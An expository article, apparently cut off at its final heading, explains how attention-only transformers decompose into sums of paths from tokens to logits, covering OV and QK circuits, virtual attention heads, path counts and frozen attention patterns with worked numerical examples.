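# Attention-only transformers as sums of paths from tokens to logits

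## What an attention-only transformer computes

A transformer is a neural network for processing sequences, and most large language models are transformers. For every position in a text, a language model of this kind returns a probability for each possible next piece of text. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the architecture for machine translation. It alternates attention layers, which carry information from one position to another, with MLP (multi-layer perceptron, or feed-forward) layers, which transform the vector at each position separately. An attention-only transformer omits the MLP layers.

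Attention-only transformers matter to interpretability, the study of what trained networks have learned to compute. Apart from a rescaling step called layer normalisation, an attention-only transformer can be rewritten exactly as a sum of terms, each of which follows one path from the input to the output. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic developed this method in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (2021) and applied it to models with at most two layers. GPT-3, by comparison, has 96 layers and alternates attention with MLPs. The derivation needs only a handful of matrices, each of which can be explained in a short sentence.

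### From words to vectors

A language model works on tokens, the entries of a fixed vocabulary. Real vocabularies consist mostly of common words and word fragments such as "ing", and the one that Elhage and colleagues used has about 50,000 entries. *Formal Algorithms for Transformers* (Phuong and Hutter, 2022) illustrates tokens with the sentence "My grandma makes the best apple pie." If, for simplicity, every word is one token and the model receives the first six, it should give "pie" a high probability at the position of "apple". It also makes a prediction at every earlier position, so at "grandma" it estimates what follows "My grandma".

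The token at position $i$ enters the model as a one-hot vector $t_i$: a column of about 50,000 numbers, all zero except for a single 1 at the entry that stands for that token. The embedding matrix $W_E$ turns it into a much shorter vector,

$$x_i^0 = W_E\, t_i .$$

Multiplying a matrix by a one-hot vector picks out one column, so $W_E$ is in effect a table with one column per vocabulary entry. In the typical model Elhage and colleagues describe, each column has 768 numbers. At this stage, the vector for "apple" is the same in every text that contains the word.

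Each attention layer then computes a new vector for every position and adds it to the vector already there. Elhage and colleagues call this running sum the residual stream. It is the embedding plus everything the layers have added so far, and it does no processing itself. Other papers often call these vectors embeddings too, but Elhage and colleagues avoid the word because, after a layer or two, the vector at "apple" may hold information about "grandma" and so no longer represent just one word. Since layers only add, each layer's contribution stays in the stream unless a later layer adds something that cancels it.

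### One attention head

An attention layer consists of several heads that run in parallel. Each head has its own learned weight matrices, $W_Q$, $W_K$, $W_V$ and $W_O$. We now follow one head at the position of the third token, "makes".

The head multiplies the stream vector at "makes" by $W_Q$ to get a query, $q_3 = W_Q x_3$. It multiplies the stream vector at every position $j$ by $W_K$ to get a key, $k_j = W_K x_j$. Queries and keys are short, typically 64 numbers each. The dot product of a query and a key gives a score for that pair of positions:

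$$s_{ij} = \frac{q_i^\top k_j}{\sqrt{d_\text{head}}} .$$

Here $d_\text{head}$ is the number of entries in the query vector. Vaswani and colleagues divided by its square root because the dot product of two vectors with many entries tends to be large. If the entries are independent with mean 0 and variance 1, the dot product has variance $d_\text{head}$. They suspected that large scores push the next step into a region where training barely changes the weights. The divisor is a constant, so one can absorb it into $W_Q$ and leave it out of the formulas, as Elhage and colleagues do.

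The head then applies the causal mask, which sets the score of every position after the current one to minus infinity. Without the mask, the model could read the word after "makes" from the input and would learn nothing useful about predicting it. With the mask, "makes" has one score each for "My", "grandma" and "makes" itself. A softmax turns the scores into weights by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials, so the masked positions get a weight of exactly zero. If the remaining scores were 0, 2 and 1 (invented numbers), the exponentials would be 1, 7.39 and 2.72, and the weights would be 0.09, 0.67 and 0.24.

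Doing the same for every position gives a square table of weights $A$, the attention pattern. Row $i$ corresponds to the destination, the position that receives information, and column $j$ to the source, the position that supplies it. Every row sums to 1.

Up to this point the head has only fixed proportions. To produce an output it multiplies each stream vector by $W_V$ to get a value, $v_j = W_V x_j$, averages the values with the weights in row $i$, and multiplies the average by $W_O$, which brings it back to the length of a stream vector:

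$$r_i = \sum_{j \le i} A_{ij}\, v_j, \qquad h(x)_i = W_O\, r_i .$$

In the example, the head would add to the stream at "makes" a vector built for two thirds from "grandma".

So far, word order affects the calculation only through the mask. Elhage and colleagues encoded position by adding a vector to each stream vector just before multiplying by $W_Q$ and $W_K$, but not before multiplying by $W_V$. Position then affects where a head reads but not what it copies. Rotary encoding, a popular alternative, rotates queries and keys by an angle that depends on their position. As *RoVE* (2026) explains, this makes the pattern depend on the distance between two positions and also leaves the value side of the head unchanged. The formulas below omit the position vectors for brevity.

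### Heads add up

Vaswani and colleagues described the output of a whole layer differently. In their account the layer stacks the averaged values $r_i$ of all heads into one long vector and multiplies it by one large output matrix. This looks as if the heads were mixed together at the end. They are not, and splitting the large matrix into one block of columns per head is enough to prove it. For two heads,

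$$\begin{bmatrix} W_O^{1} & W_O^{2} \end{bmatrix} \begin{bmatrix} r_i^{1} \\ r_i^{2} \end{bmatrix} = W_O^{1} r_i^{1} + W_O^{2} r_i^{2} .$$

The same holds for any number of heads. Elhage and colleagues note that programmers prefer the stacked form because one big multiplication runs faster on the hardware. For analysis the sum is the better form, since it gives each head a separate contribution to the stream:

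$$x_i^{1} = x_i^{0} + \sum_h h(x^0)_i .$$

Heads in the same layer are also independent of one another. They all take the same stream vectors as input, and a head's output can affect other heads only in later layers.

*Emergence of Minimal Circuits for Indirect Object Identification in Attention-Only Transformers* (Adhikari, 2025) trains models small enough that the addition can be seen directly. The vocabulary has eight tokens, six of them names, and the stream has eight dimensions. Each input lists two names and then repeats one of them, and the model has to give the other. For example, the answer to "John Mary John" is "Mary". A model with one layer and one head splits its probability about evenly between the two names. With two heads of half the size, and no more parameters, the model gets every sequence right. One head adds a vector that points mostly along the sum of the two names'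 embeddings, and the other adds one that points mostly along the right name's embedding minus the repeated name's. When these vectors are added, the repeated name's embedding roughly cancels and the right name's remains.

Adhikari notes that the heads' roles are not fully separate, because the second head's output also points partly along the sum. Every training batch contained all 60 possible sequences, so the perfect score shows that the model fitted the task, but there were no unseen sequences to test it on.

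### Two matrices per head

The three steps on the value side collapse into one. $W_O$ is the same at every position, so it can move inside the sum:

$$h(x)_i = W_O \sum_{j \le i} A_{ij}\, W_V x_j = \sum_{j \le i} A_{ij}\, W_{OV}\, x_j, \qquad W_{OV} = W_O W_V .$$

The same substitution works for the scores:

$$q_i^\top k_j = (W_Q x_i)^\top (W_K x_j) = x_i^\top W_{QK}\, x_j, \qquad W_{QK} = W_Q^\top W_K .$$

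The four matrices of a head affect the model's output only through two products. For any invertible $64 \times 64$ matrix $R$, replacing $W_V$ by $R W_V$ and $W_O$ by $W_O R^{-1}$ changes the value vectors but not the head's output. A pattern in the entries of $W_V$ alone may therefore be an accident of training, whereas $W_{OV}$ doesn't have this ambiguity because the replacement leaves it unchanged. The same argument applies to $W_Q$ and $W_K$.

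Running a model in this form would be inefficient, because $W_{OV}$ is a 768 × 768 matrix with about 590,000 entries, while $W_O$ and $W_V$ together have about 98,000. The extra entries add no information. Everything the head moves passes through a value vector of 64 numbers, so $W_{OV}$ has rank at most 64 and its outputs all lie in a 64-dimensional subspace of the stream. A head can therefore write to a small part of the stream and leave the rest unchanged.

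$W_{QK}$, through the pattern $A$, determines which positions a head reads from and in what proportions. $W_{OV}$ determines what the head takes from a position it reads and what it writes at the destination. If "makes" and "best" both give "grandma" a weight of 0.4 in some head, that head adds the same vector to both on account of "grandma". *Legible-by-Construction* (2026) describes where a head reads as already legible, since anyone can plot an attention pattern, and what it writes as opaque. That is fair for a single text, but the plot shows only where the head read in that text. The general rule is in $W_{QK}$, which is just as dense a matrix as $W_{OV}$.

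### From the stream to a prediction

After the last layer the unembedding matrix $W_U$ turns each stream vector into logits, one score for every token in the vocabulary:

$$\ell_i = W_U\, x_i^{\text{final}} .$$

A final softmax converts the logits into probabilities, which depend only on the differences between logits. The ratio of the probability of "pie" to that of "tree" is $e$ raised to the logit of "pie" minus the logit of "tree", so a head that raises the logit of "pie" by 1 and leaves that of "tree" unchanged makes "pie" about 2.7 times as likely relative to "tree". Multiplication by $W_U$ distributes over addition, so each part of the model that added something to the stream adds its own term to every logit, as Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024) show in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*.

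In a one-layer model, the residual stream vector at source position $j$ is $W_E t_j$, so a head that attends to it with full weight changes the logits by $W_U W_{OV} W_E\, t_j$. The matrix $W_U W_{OV} W_E$ is the head's OV circuit. Its columns correspond to source tokens and its rows to output tokens. The column for "apple" gives the effect of attending to "apple" on every logit, and the entry in the row for "pie" is the effect on the logit for "pie". The QK circuit of a first-layer head, $W_E^\top W_{QK} W_E$, gives the attention score for any pair of tokens, with destination tokens on the rows and source tokens on the columns.

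These layouts depend on whether token vectors are columns or rows, which varies between papers. All formulas here follow Elhage and colleagues, who write one column vector per token, with matrices acting from the left. Phuong and Hutter also use columns but report that row vectors are the default in the transformer literature. Ferrando and colleagues use rows, so in their primer they write the same OV circuit as $W_E W_{OV} W_U$, with source tokens on the rows. They also call $W_{OV}$ alone the "OV circuit" and the vocabulary-sized version the full OV circuit. The sizes below are for Elhage and colleagues' typical model, which has 12 heads per layer.

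| Matrix | Rows × columns | What it maps |
|---|---|---|
| $W_E$ | 768 × about 50,000 | token to stream vector |
| $W_Q$, $W_K$, $W_V$ | 64 × 768 | stream vector to query, key or value |
| $W_O$ | 768 × 64 | averaged values to stream vector |
| $W_{OV}$ | 768 × 768 | stream vector at the source to stream vector at the destination |
| $W_{QK}$ | 768 × 768 | pair of stream vectors to attention score |
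| $W_U$ | about 50,000 × 768 | stream vector to logits |

### What the model omits, and why

Leaving out biases and layer normalisation loses little generality. A bias is a constant vector that a layer adds after a matrix multiplication. The matrix can include the bias as an extra column if every stream vector has an extra entry that always equals 1. Layer normalisation, which rescales the stream vector before each layer uses it, can be merged into the neighbouring matrices except for a scaling factor that changes with the input.

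Leaving out the MLP layers of a standard dense transformer removes two thirds of the parameters in its attention and MLP layers. An attention layer usually has $4d^2$ parameters, where $d$ is the length of a stream vector, and an MLP layer of inner width $w$ has $2dw$, according to *Generalization and Scaling Laws for Mixture-of-Experts Transformers* (2026). Vaswani and colleagues set $w = 4d$, which became standard and gives the MLP layer $8d^2$ parameters. Many recent models instead replace each MLP layer with a large set of alternatives called experts and use only a few of them for any one token. DeepSeek-V3 has 256 experts to choose from, according to *Tying the Loop* (2026).

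Elhage and colleagues left out the MLP layers so that they could study attention heads by themselves first. By 2021 researchers had already analyzed image-recognition networks neuron by neuron, but those networks contain nothing like an attention head. The team had also tried to analyze MLP layers and made far less progress, which they called a major weakness of their work. An MLP layer applies a non-linear function to each of its neurons, so its weight matrices cannot be multiplied into one, as $W_O$ and $W_V$ can.

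In an attention-only model, every step from the one-hot tokens to the logits is a matrix multiplication or an addition, except for the steps that compute the attention pattern $A$. Loftus, Ripa and Troitskii (2024) write in *Formulation*, a set of course notes, that everything in an attention layer is linear apart from the softmax. Strictly, the scores are not linear either, since each is a product of two stream vectors, but both the scores and the softmax are used only to compute $A$.

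## Multiplying out the layers into a sum of paths

Once the attention patterns are given, only matrix multiplications and additions remain, and these obey the distributive law, as in $(1+a)(1+b) = 1+a+b+ab$. Elhage and colleagues write the whole network as a product with one factor per layer and multiply it out. In each factor, the 1 stands for the residual stream bypassing the layer, and the letter stands for what the layer's heads add to the stream. A two-layer model therefore has four terms, one for the path that bypasses both layers, one for the path through only the first, one for the path through only the second, and one for the path through both. Elhage and colleagues call this method path expansion because each term corresponds to one path from the tokens to the logits.

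### One symbol for two operations

The tensor product, written $\otimes$, expresses both operations of a head at once: the averaging over positions with the weights in $A$, and the multiplication of each vector by $W_{OV}$. For a square table of weights $A$ and a matrix $W$, the operation $A \otimes W$ turns a list of vectors $x_1, \dots, x_n$ into a new list whose $i$-th vector is

$$\big((A \otimes W)\,x\big)_i = \sum_j A_{ij}\, W x_j .$$

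The left factor mixes positions, and the right factor acts on each vector separately. A head's output is $(A \otimes W_{OV})\,x$, which is a shorter form of the formula from the previous section. If the left factor is the identity matrix $\text{Id}$, nothing moves between positions, so $\text{Id} \otimes W_E$ embeds each token at its own position.

If we stack all the stream vectors into one long column, we can also write $A \otimes W$ as an ordinary matrix whose block in row $i$ and column $j$ is $A_{ij} W$. The models that Elhage and colleagues trained accept 2,048 tokens, so with 768 numbers per token this matrix would have about 1.6 million rows and as many columns. The 4.2 million entries of $A$ and the 590,000 entries of $W$ determine all 2.5 trillion of its entries. A head is therefore a very restricted kind of linear map, which makes the expansion readable.

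When one such operation follows another, the left factors multiply with each other and so do the right factors:

$$(A \otimes W)(B \otimes V) = (AB) \otimes (WV) .$$

Writing out the sums proves it. The entries of $A$ and $B$ are plain numbers, so they can move past the matrices:

$$\sum_j A_{ij}\, W \Big( \sum_k B_{jk}\, V x_k \Big) = \sum_k \Big( \sum_j A_{ij} B_{jk} \Big)\, W V\, x_k .$$

The rest of the derivation uses only this rule and the distributive law.

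### The one-layer model

A one-layer model embeds the tokens, adds the output of its heads to the stream, and unembeds the result. As a product, to be read from right to left, the model $T$ is

$$T = (\text{Id} \otimes W_U)\Big(\text{Id} + \sum_h A^h \otimes W_{OV}^h\Big)(\text{Id} \otimes W_E) .$$

The first $\text{Id}$ in the middle bracket is the stream itself. Multiplying out gives

$$T = \text{Id} \otimes W_U W_E \;+\; \sum_h A^h \otimes \big(W_U W_{OV}^h W_E\big) .$$

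Applied to the one-hot tokens $t_1, \dots, t_n$, this gives the logits at position $i$:

$$\ell_i = W_U W_E\, t_i + \sum_h \sum_{j \le i} A_{ij}^h\, W_U W_{OV}^h W_E\, t_j .$$

A layer with 12 heads gives 13 terms. Each head's term has its attention pattern on the left of the $\otimes$ and its OV circuit on the right. The sum exactly equals the original model's logits, as long as the model has no layer normalisation.

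The remaining term, $W_U W_E$, is the direct path, and it depends only on the present token. A model with no attention layers would consist of this term alone and could at best learn bigram statistics, or how often each token follows each other token. In a model with heads, some of the other terms also help to predict the next token from the present one, so Elhage and colleagues expect the direct path to supply what those terms leave out. They report that it often covers pairs that no general grammatical rule would predict, such as "Obama" after "Barack". They also point out that the unembedding, despite its name, should not be the inverse of the embedding, because the direct path would then predict the present token again.

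### An example with three tokens

Suppose the vocabulary is A, B and C, the context is "A B", and the model has one layer with one head. All numbers in this example are invented, and logits appear in the order A, B, C.

The direct path from "B" gives the logits $(0, 0, 1)$, so by itself it favours C. The head's OV circuit has the column $(2, 0, 0)$ for A, $(0, 1, 0)$ for B and $(0, 0, 2)$ for C. Attending to any of these tokens therefore makes that token more likely to come next.

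At the position of "B", the head's attention score is $\ln 3$ for "A" and 0 for "B". The exponentials are 3 and 1, so the softmax gives the weights 0.75 and 0.25. The head contributes

$$0.75 \times (2,0,0) + 0.25 \times (0,1,0) = (1.5,\ 0.25,\ 0),$$

and the direct path adds $(0, 0, 1)$. The logits after "B" are $(1.5, 0.25, 1)$.

| Contribution | Logit of A | Logit of B | Logit of C |
|---|---|---|---|
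| Direct path from "B" | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Head, from "A" with weight 0.75 | 1.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Head, from "B" with weight 0.25 | 0 | 0.25 | 0 |
| Total | 1.5 | 0.25 | 1 |

The final softmax turns these logits into probabilities of about 0.53, 0.15 and 0.32. With the direct path alone they would be 0.21, 0.21 and 0.58, so the head changes the most likely next token from C to A. The table shows that the whole logit of A comes from the token "A", through the head.

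The weights in each row of an attention pattern sum to 1, so the head's contribution is always a weighted average of columns of its OV circuit. The largest entry in the row for A is 2, so this head can never add more than 2 to the logit of A, no matter how long the context is.

The split by path applies to logits, not probabilities. The head's last contribution adds 0.25 to the logit of B and nothing to the logit of A. It still lowers the probability of A from 0.55 to 0.53, because the softmax divides by a total that includes all three tokens.

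### Two layers and virtual attention heads

A second attention layer puts a second bracket into the product, to the left of the first. With $H_1$ and $H_2$ for the sets of heads in the two layers,

$$T = (\text{Id} \otimes W_U)\Big(\text{Id} + \sum_{h_2 \in H_2} A^{h_2} \otimes W_{OV}^{h_2}\Big)\Big(\text{Id} + \sum_{h_1 \in H_1} A^{h_1} \otimes W_{OV}^{h_1}\Big)(\text{Id} \otimes W_E) .$$

Multiplying out gives

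$$T = \text{Id} \otimes W_U W_E + \sum_{h \in H_1 \cup H_2} A^h \otimes \big(W_U W_{OV}^h W_E\big) + \sum_{h_2 \in H_2} \sum_{h_1 \in H_1} \big(A^{h_2} A^{h_1}\big) \otimes \big(W_U W_{OV}^{h_2} W_{OV}^{h_1} W_E\big) .$$

The direct path and the single-head terms have the same form as before. The new double sum has one term for each pair of a first-layer head and a second-layer head. The first head moves information from position $k$ to position $j$, and the second moves it from $j$ to $i$. The pair has its own pattern, $A^{h_2} A^{h_1}$, and its own output-value matrix, $W_{OV}^{h_2} W_{OV}^{h_1}$. These two matrices determine what a head contributes to the logits, so Elhage and colleagues call the pair a virtual attention head. Heads in the same layer don't form such pairs because they work independently.

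The three-token example shows how two patterns multiply. At position "A" the causal mask leaves only "A" itself, so the first row of every pattern is $(1, 0)$. The second row of the first head's pattern is $(0.75, 0.25)$, as before. If the second row of the second head's pattern is $(0.5, 0.5)$, the product is

$$\begin{bmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0.5 & 0.5 \end{bmatrix} \begin{bmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0.75 & 0.25 \end{bmatrix} = \begin{bmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0.875 & 0.125 \end{bmatrix} .$$

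The virtual head gives "A" a weight of 0.875, more than either head does alone. Information from "A" can reach the position of "B" in two ways. It can stay at "A" in the first layer and move in the second, with weight $1 \times 0.5$, or move in the first layer and stay in the second, with weight $0.75 \times 0.5$. Information from "B" has to stay in place in both layers, so its weight is only $0.25 \times 0.5 = 0.125$. The row again sums to 1 because an average of averages is also an average.

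To complete the example, suppose that the second head's OV circuit has the column $(1, 0, 0)$ for A and $(0, 0, 1)$ for B, and that the virtual head's has $(0, 4, 0)$ for A and only zeros for B. The two-layer model then has four paths:

| Path | Weight on "A" | Weight on "B" | Logits added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct path | 0 | 1 | (0, 0, 1) |
| First-layer head only | 0.75 | 0.25 | (1.5, 0.25, 0) |
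| Second-layer head only | 0.5 | 0.5 | (0.5, 0, 0.5) |
| First-layer head, then second-layer head | 0.875 | 0.125 | (0, 3.5, 0) |
| Total | | | (2, 3.75, 1.5) |

B is now the most likely next token, almost entirely because of the path through both heads. One would not expect this from either head's OV circuit alone.

Nor can one obtain the virtual head's OV circuit by multiplying the OV circuits of the two heads. That product would contain $W_E W_U$ in the middle, as if the model turned the first head's output into logits and then embedded the logits again. In the model, the second head reads the first head's output directly from the stream. The factors that matter are

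$$W_{OV}^{h_2} W_{OV}^{h_1} = W_O^{h_2} \big(W_V^{h_2} W_O^{h_1}\big) W_V^{h_1} .$$

The bracket is a $64 \times 64$ matrix that connects the output of one head to the value vector of the next. Elhage and colleagues call such products virtual weights because they link two layers that share no weights. If $W_V^{h_2}$ gives zero for every vector the first head can write, the bracket is zero and the path contributes nothing.

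Elhage and colleagues expect many pairs of heads to bypass each other in this way, because each head uses only 64 of the stream's 768 dimensions. In *An introduction to graphical tensor notation for mechanistic interpretability*, Taylor (2024) shares this intuition but notes that twelve heads of 64 dimensions can fill all 768, so a fair number of heads must interact with heads in the previous layer unless their contributions are small.

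Virtual heads can do things that a single head cannot easily do. If two heads each attend to the previous token, the product of their patterns attends to the token two places back. Elhage and colleagues often found heads that attend one token back but none that attend two back, and they suggest that virtual heads may already provide whatever is useful about attending two back. Similarly, a head that attends to the previous clause and a head that attends to the subject of a clause could together attend to the subject of the previous clause.

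Elhage and colleagues also argue that virtual heads could perform simple tasks efficiently. An ordinary head uses a whole attention pattern and 64 dimensions for one task, which is wasteful if the task is to determine whether a text is in the first or third person. A virtual head needs no weights of its own. Despite this potential, virtual heads turned out to matter little in the small two-layer models of the same paper.

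### What the count includes

In each layer a path goes either through one of the $H$ heads or past all of them, so it has $1+H$ options. With $L$ layers there are

$$(1+H)^L = \sum_{k=0}^{L} \binom{L}{k} H^k$$

paths. The term for $k$ counts the paths of order $k$, those that pass through exactly $k$ heads. There are $\binom{L}{k}$ ways to choose the layers in which the path uses a head, and $H$ heads to choose from in each of those layers. One can simplify the bookkeeping by treating the stream as one more head, with the identity matrix as both its pattern and its output-value matrix. Elhage and colleagues mention this option but keep the stream separate, because it behaves differently from a real head.

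For a path $\pi$ through the heads $h_1, \dots, h_k$, in the order of their layers, the general formula is

$$T = \sum_\pi A_\pi \otimes W_\pi, \qquad A_\pi = A^{h_k} \cdots A^{h_1}, \qquad W_\pi = W_U W_{OV}^{h_k} \cdots W_{OV}^{h_1} W_E .$$

For the direct path, $A_\pi$ is the identity.

Two layers of 12 heads have $1 + 24 + 144 = 169$ paths, few enough to examine one by one. Twelve layers of 12 heads have $13^{12}$, or about $2.3 \times 10^{13}$:

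| Order | Number of paths, 12 layers of 12 heads |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 144 |
| 2 | 9,504 |
| 3 | 380,160 |
| 4 to 10 | about 5.5 × 10¹² |
| 11 | about 8.9 × 10¹² |
| 12 | about 8.9 × 10¹² |

More than three quarters of these paths go through a head in at least 11 of the 12 layers. The number of paths of any fixed order grows more slowly as layers are added. The number of single heads is proportional to the number of layers, the number of virtual heads made of two heads grows roughly with the square of the number of layers, and the number made of three grows roughly with the cube.

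The model runs each of its 144 heads once and adds the results to the stream without computing these terms one by one, just as one can multiply twelve brackets of numbers without expanding them. The expansion is a tool for analysis, and Taylor expects it to help only if relatively few terms, preferably of low order, account for most of the output. Testing this takes experiments, because the number of paths doesn't show how much each one contributes.

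Taylor counts ten terms for two layers when all the heads of a layer are grouped together, but the rule above gives only four. The difference comes from the attention patterns. A second-layer head reads the stream three times, for its queries, keys and values, and each time the stream contains both the original embeddings and what the first layer added. Separating these two sources in all three places gives $2^3 = 8$ terms for the second layer. The direct path and the first layer add one term each, which makes ten.

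As Taylor points out, this expansion is not strictly valid, because queries and keys enter through a softmax, which does not distribute over sums. The exact expansion treats each attention pattern as fixed and separates the two sources only on the value side. Any influence of the first layer on where a second-layer head attends is then included in $A^{h_2}$ and has no separate term. Elhage and colleagues find this influence by expanding the attention scores separately.

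### An earlier theorem with the same structure

The decomposition had appeared in print nine months before Elhage and colleagues published theirs. In March 2021, Dong, Cordonnier and Loukas (2021), in *Attention is not all you need*, derived it for networks built from attention layers. Their purpose was to prove that attention makes the vectors at all positions more and more alike with depth if nothing counteracts it. They write tokens as rows, so position mixing acts from the left and weights act from the right. Their Theorem 2.1 states that for an input $X$ the output is

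$$\text{SAN}(X) = \sum_{\text{path}} P_\text{path}\, X\, W_\text{path} + \mathbf{1} b^\top .$$

SAN stands for self-attention network. $P_\text{path}$ is the product of the attention patterns along the path, and it depends on the input. Its entries are non-negative and every row sums to 1. $W_\text{path}$ is the product of the heads' weight matrices, and neither it nor the vector $b$ depends on the input. $\mathbf{1}$ is a column of ones, so the last term adds $b$ at every position.

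That last term contains all the biases on the value and output side, from every layer and head. They collapse into one vector because of the row sums. Suppose a layer adds the bias $c$ to the stream at every position. A later head averages these identical copies and multiplies by its weights,

$$\sum_j A_{ij}\, W_{OV}\, c = W_{OV}\, c ,$$

and the result is again the same vector at every position, whatever the attention pattern. After the unembedding it amounts to a fixed bonus or penalty for each vocabulary token. Biases in queries and keys affect only the attention patterns. A key bias has no effect even there, because it adds the same amount to every score in a row and the softmax cancels it.

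The theorem covers networks with skip connections, which add each layer's input to its output. But the next sentence gives the number of paths as $H^L$, which is correct only without skip connections. Later in the paper, Dong and colleagues give the number of paths of length $l$ (their word for order) as $\binom{L}{l} H^l$, which sums over $l$ to $(1+H)^L$.

The theorem differs from the formula for $T$ in two ways. First, Dong and colleagues stop at the output vectors, so each of their weight factors maps stream vectors to stream vectors. Elhage and colleagues include the embedding and the unembedding, so each of their weight factors maps vocabulary to vocabulary, and its entries give the effect of a given source token on the logit of a given output token. Second, the two papers differ on how independent the paths are. Elhage and colleagues write that one can reason about each path of a one-layer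 model independently. Dong and colleagues are more careful, saying that the weight factors are independent but the paths interact through the position factors, which all depend on the same input.

Elhage and colleagues name the paper by Dong and colleagues as the most striking example of earlier work that contains their mathematics, and write that it derives the same structure as their own expansion of the logits. They say their contribution is using such mathematics to find out what trained models compute. Dong and colleagues in turn point to a 2016 paper by Veit and colleagues, which described residual networks, which also have skip connections, as collections of paths of different lengths. O'Neill (2025), in *Self-Attention as a Parametric Endofunctor*, restated the paths in category theory, as compositions of maps whose results add up to the logits. That treatment covers only the linear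 parts and omits the softmax.

With layer normalisation, the sum in the theorem keeps its form, but according to Dong and colleagues the weight factors also depend on the input. Elhage and colleagues describe the same effect as a reweighting, in which the variable part of each normalisation multiplies the paths that go through it by a number. Paths through different layers are multiplied by different numbers, which makes their importance hard to compare.

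### Where word order enters

In the formula for $T$, only the left factor of each term acts on positions. If word order affects only the patterns, the weight factors are the same for a source token one place back and for one a thousand places back. That holds for both schemes described earlier, the position vectors of Elhage and colleagues and rotary encoding. *RoVE* writes the rotary attention score, before division by the usual constant, as

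$$s_{ij} = (W_Q x_i)^\top R_{j-i}\, (W_K x_j) ,$$

where $R_{j-i}$ is the rotation matrix for the offset between the two positions. The rotation stays inside the softmax, so each head still contributes a single term $A^h \otimes (W_U W_{OV}^h W_E)$. In the three-token example, inserting other words between "A" and "B" could change the weight of 0.75, but attending to "A" with full weight would still add $(2, 0, 0)$.

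The original transformer of Vaswani and colleagues works differently. It adds a position vector $p_j$ to each token's embedding at the start, so the stream at position $j$ begins as $W_E t_j + p_j$ and the values contain position too. The expansion stays exact, but every path now has two possible starting points. For one layer the additional terms are

$$W_U\, p_i + \sum_h \sum_{j \le i} A_{ij}^h\, W_U W_{OV}^h\, p_j .$$

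Paths that start from the positional embeddings add to the logits according to a token's position, and the token's identity affects them only through the attention pattern. Including these paths gives a one-layer model with 12 heads 26 terms instead of 13.

The method that *RoVE* introduces, rotary value embeddings, breaks the one-term-per-head form. It rotates the values as well, so a head's output-value matrix becomes $W_O^h R_\delta W_V^h$ for a source at offset $\delta = j - i$. One matrix no longer describes what the head writes, and each head splits into one term per offset:

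$$T = \text{Id} \otimes W_U W_E + \sum_h \sum_\delta \big(A^h \odot S^\delta\big) \otimes \big(W_U W_O^h R_\delta W_V^h W_E\big) .$$

Here $S^\delta$ is a table with a 1 wherever the source lies at offset $\delta$ and 0 elsewhere, and $\odot$ multiplies two tables entry by entry. The left factor therefore keeps only the part of the pattern at that offset. *RoVE* uses a 1,024-token context for training, so a layer of 12 heads produces 12,288 such terms instead of 12.

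The result resembles a convolution, which applies a different fixed matrix to each neighbouring position and adds the results. Elhage and colleagues had noted that an attention layer is exactly a convolution if each of its heads always attends to one fixed offset. With rotated values, a single head has a matrix for every offset, each weighted by the head's attention. According to *RoVE*, the recent large language model DeepSeek-V4 uses the same operation. Its keys and values share one compressed representation, so rotating the keys also rotates the values, and the model has to rotate each head's output back.

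## What freezing the attention patterns does and leaves out

The attention patterns in the formula for $T$ are computed from the tokens, so $T$ is not a fixed linear map applied to them, although the formula looks like one. Elhage and colleagues therefore ask whether it is principled to study what a head moves separately from where it attends. They answer with a thought experiment in which the model runs twice.

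### Two runs of the same model

In the first run, the model processes a text as usual, and a researcher records the attention pattern of every head in every layer. In the second run, each head skips its queries, keys and softmax and uses the recorded pattern. On the same text, the second run gives the same logits. It can also take any other input of the same length, and its logits are a linear function of that input. For one layer, the formula for the logits is the same as before, except that everything that multiplies a token is now constant. If $\ell(t)$ stands for the logits on the input $t$, then $\ell(at + bu) = a\,\ell(t) + b\,\ell(u)$ for any two inputs $t$ and $u$ and any numbers $a$ and $b$. A weighted sum of one-hot vectors isn't a text, but linearity also means that each token in a real text adds to the logits a vector that depends only on that token and its position. Deeper models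 have the same property, because applying one linear map after another gives a linear map. Biases add a constant vector, so the map is then strictly affine rather than linear.

Normally, the tokens enter a head's output three times, through the query, the key and the value, so deleting the softmax alone would not make the head linear. If the head used its raw scores as weights, doubling every stream vector would multiply its output by eight. Freezing makes the pattern a constant, so the tokens enter only through the values. Taylor gives the general rule that the derivative of a product of tensors (arrays of numbers) with respect to one tensor is the rest of the product, provided that no tensor is a copy or a function of another. In a transformer, the pattern is a function of the tokens, and freezing removes that dependence.

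In a two-layer model, changing a token in the second run therefore changes the second-layer heads' value vectors but not their attention patterns.

### One map per text

With the attention patterns fixed at the values recorded on one text, the map from tokens to logits is linear. Patterns recorded on another text give another map, so the model as a whole is not linear.

Almost any function can be written as a matrix times its input if the matrix may depend on the input, so this property alone is weak. Squaring a number, for example, is multiplying it by itself. Freezing the multiplier at 3 gives the rule "multiply by 3", which correctly gives 9 for 3 but gives 15 instead of 25 for 5. The frozen form of a transformer is more informative because only the left factors $A_\pi$ change from text to text, while the weight factors $W_\pi$ stay the same.

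The three-token example shows what goes wrong on another input. In the text "A B", the head at "B" gives "A" a weight of 0.75 and "B" a weight of 0.25, and the logits are $(1.5, 0.25, 1)$. Now replace A by C, and suppose that the attention score from "B" to "C" is 0. The frozen map keeps the old weights and gives

$$(0,0,1) + 0.75 \times (0,0,2) + 0.25 \times (0,1,0) = (0,\ 0.25,\ 2.5) .$$

The real model computes new weights. Both scores are now 0, so the softmax gives 0.5 and 0.5, and the logits are

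$$(0,0,1) + 0.5 \times (0,0,2) + 0.5 \times (0,1,0) = (0,\ 0.5,\ 2) .$$

The frozen map correctly replaces what the first position supplies, including the loss of A's entire logit. Its error comes from keeping the attention weights fixed. A quarter of the attention should have moved from the first position to the second, which would have lowered C's logit by 0.5 and raised B's by 0.25.

Deleting a token leads to a similar error. The frozen map attributes $(1.5, 0, 0)$ to the token "A" in the original text. If the text were just "B", the head would have to put all its attention on "B", and the logits would be $(0, 1, 1)$. The presence of "A" therefore raises the logit of A by 1.5 and also lowers the logit of B by 0.75, the latter solely by taking attention away from "B".

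A frozen map is the right tool for working out how much each token contributed to a given logit, and along which path. It does not predict what the model would do if a word in the text were replaced or removed, unless the attention patterns happened to stay the same.

### Comparison with the derivative

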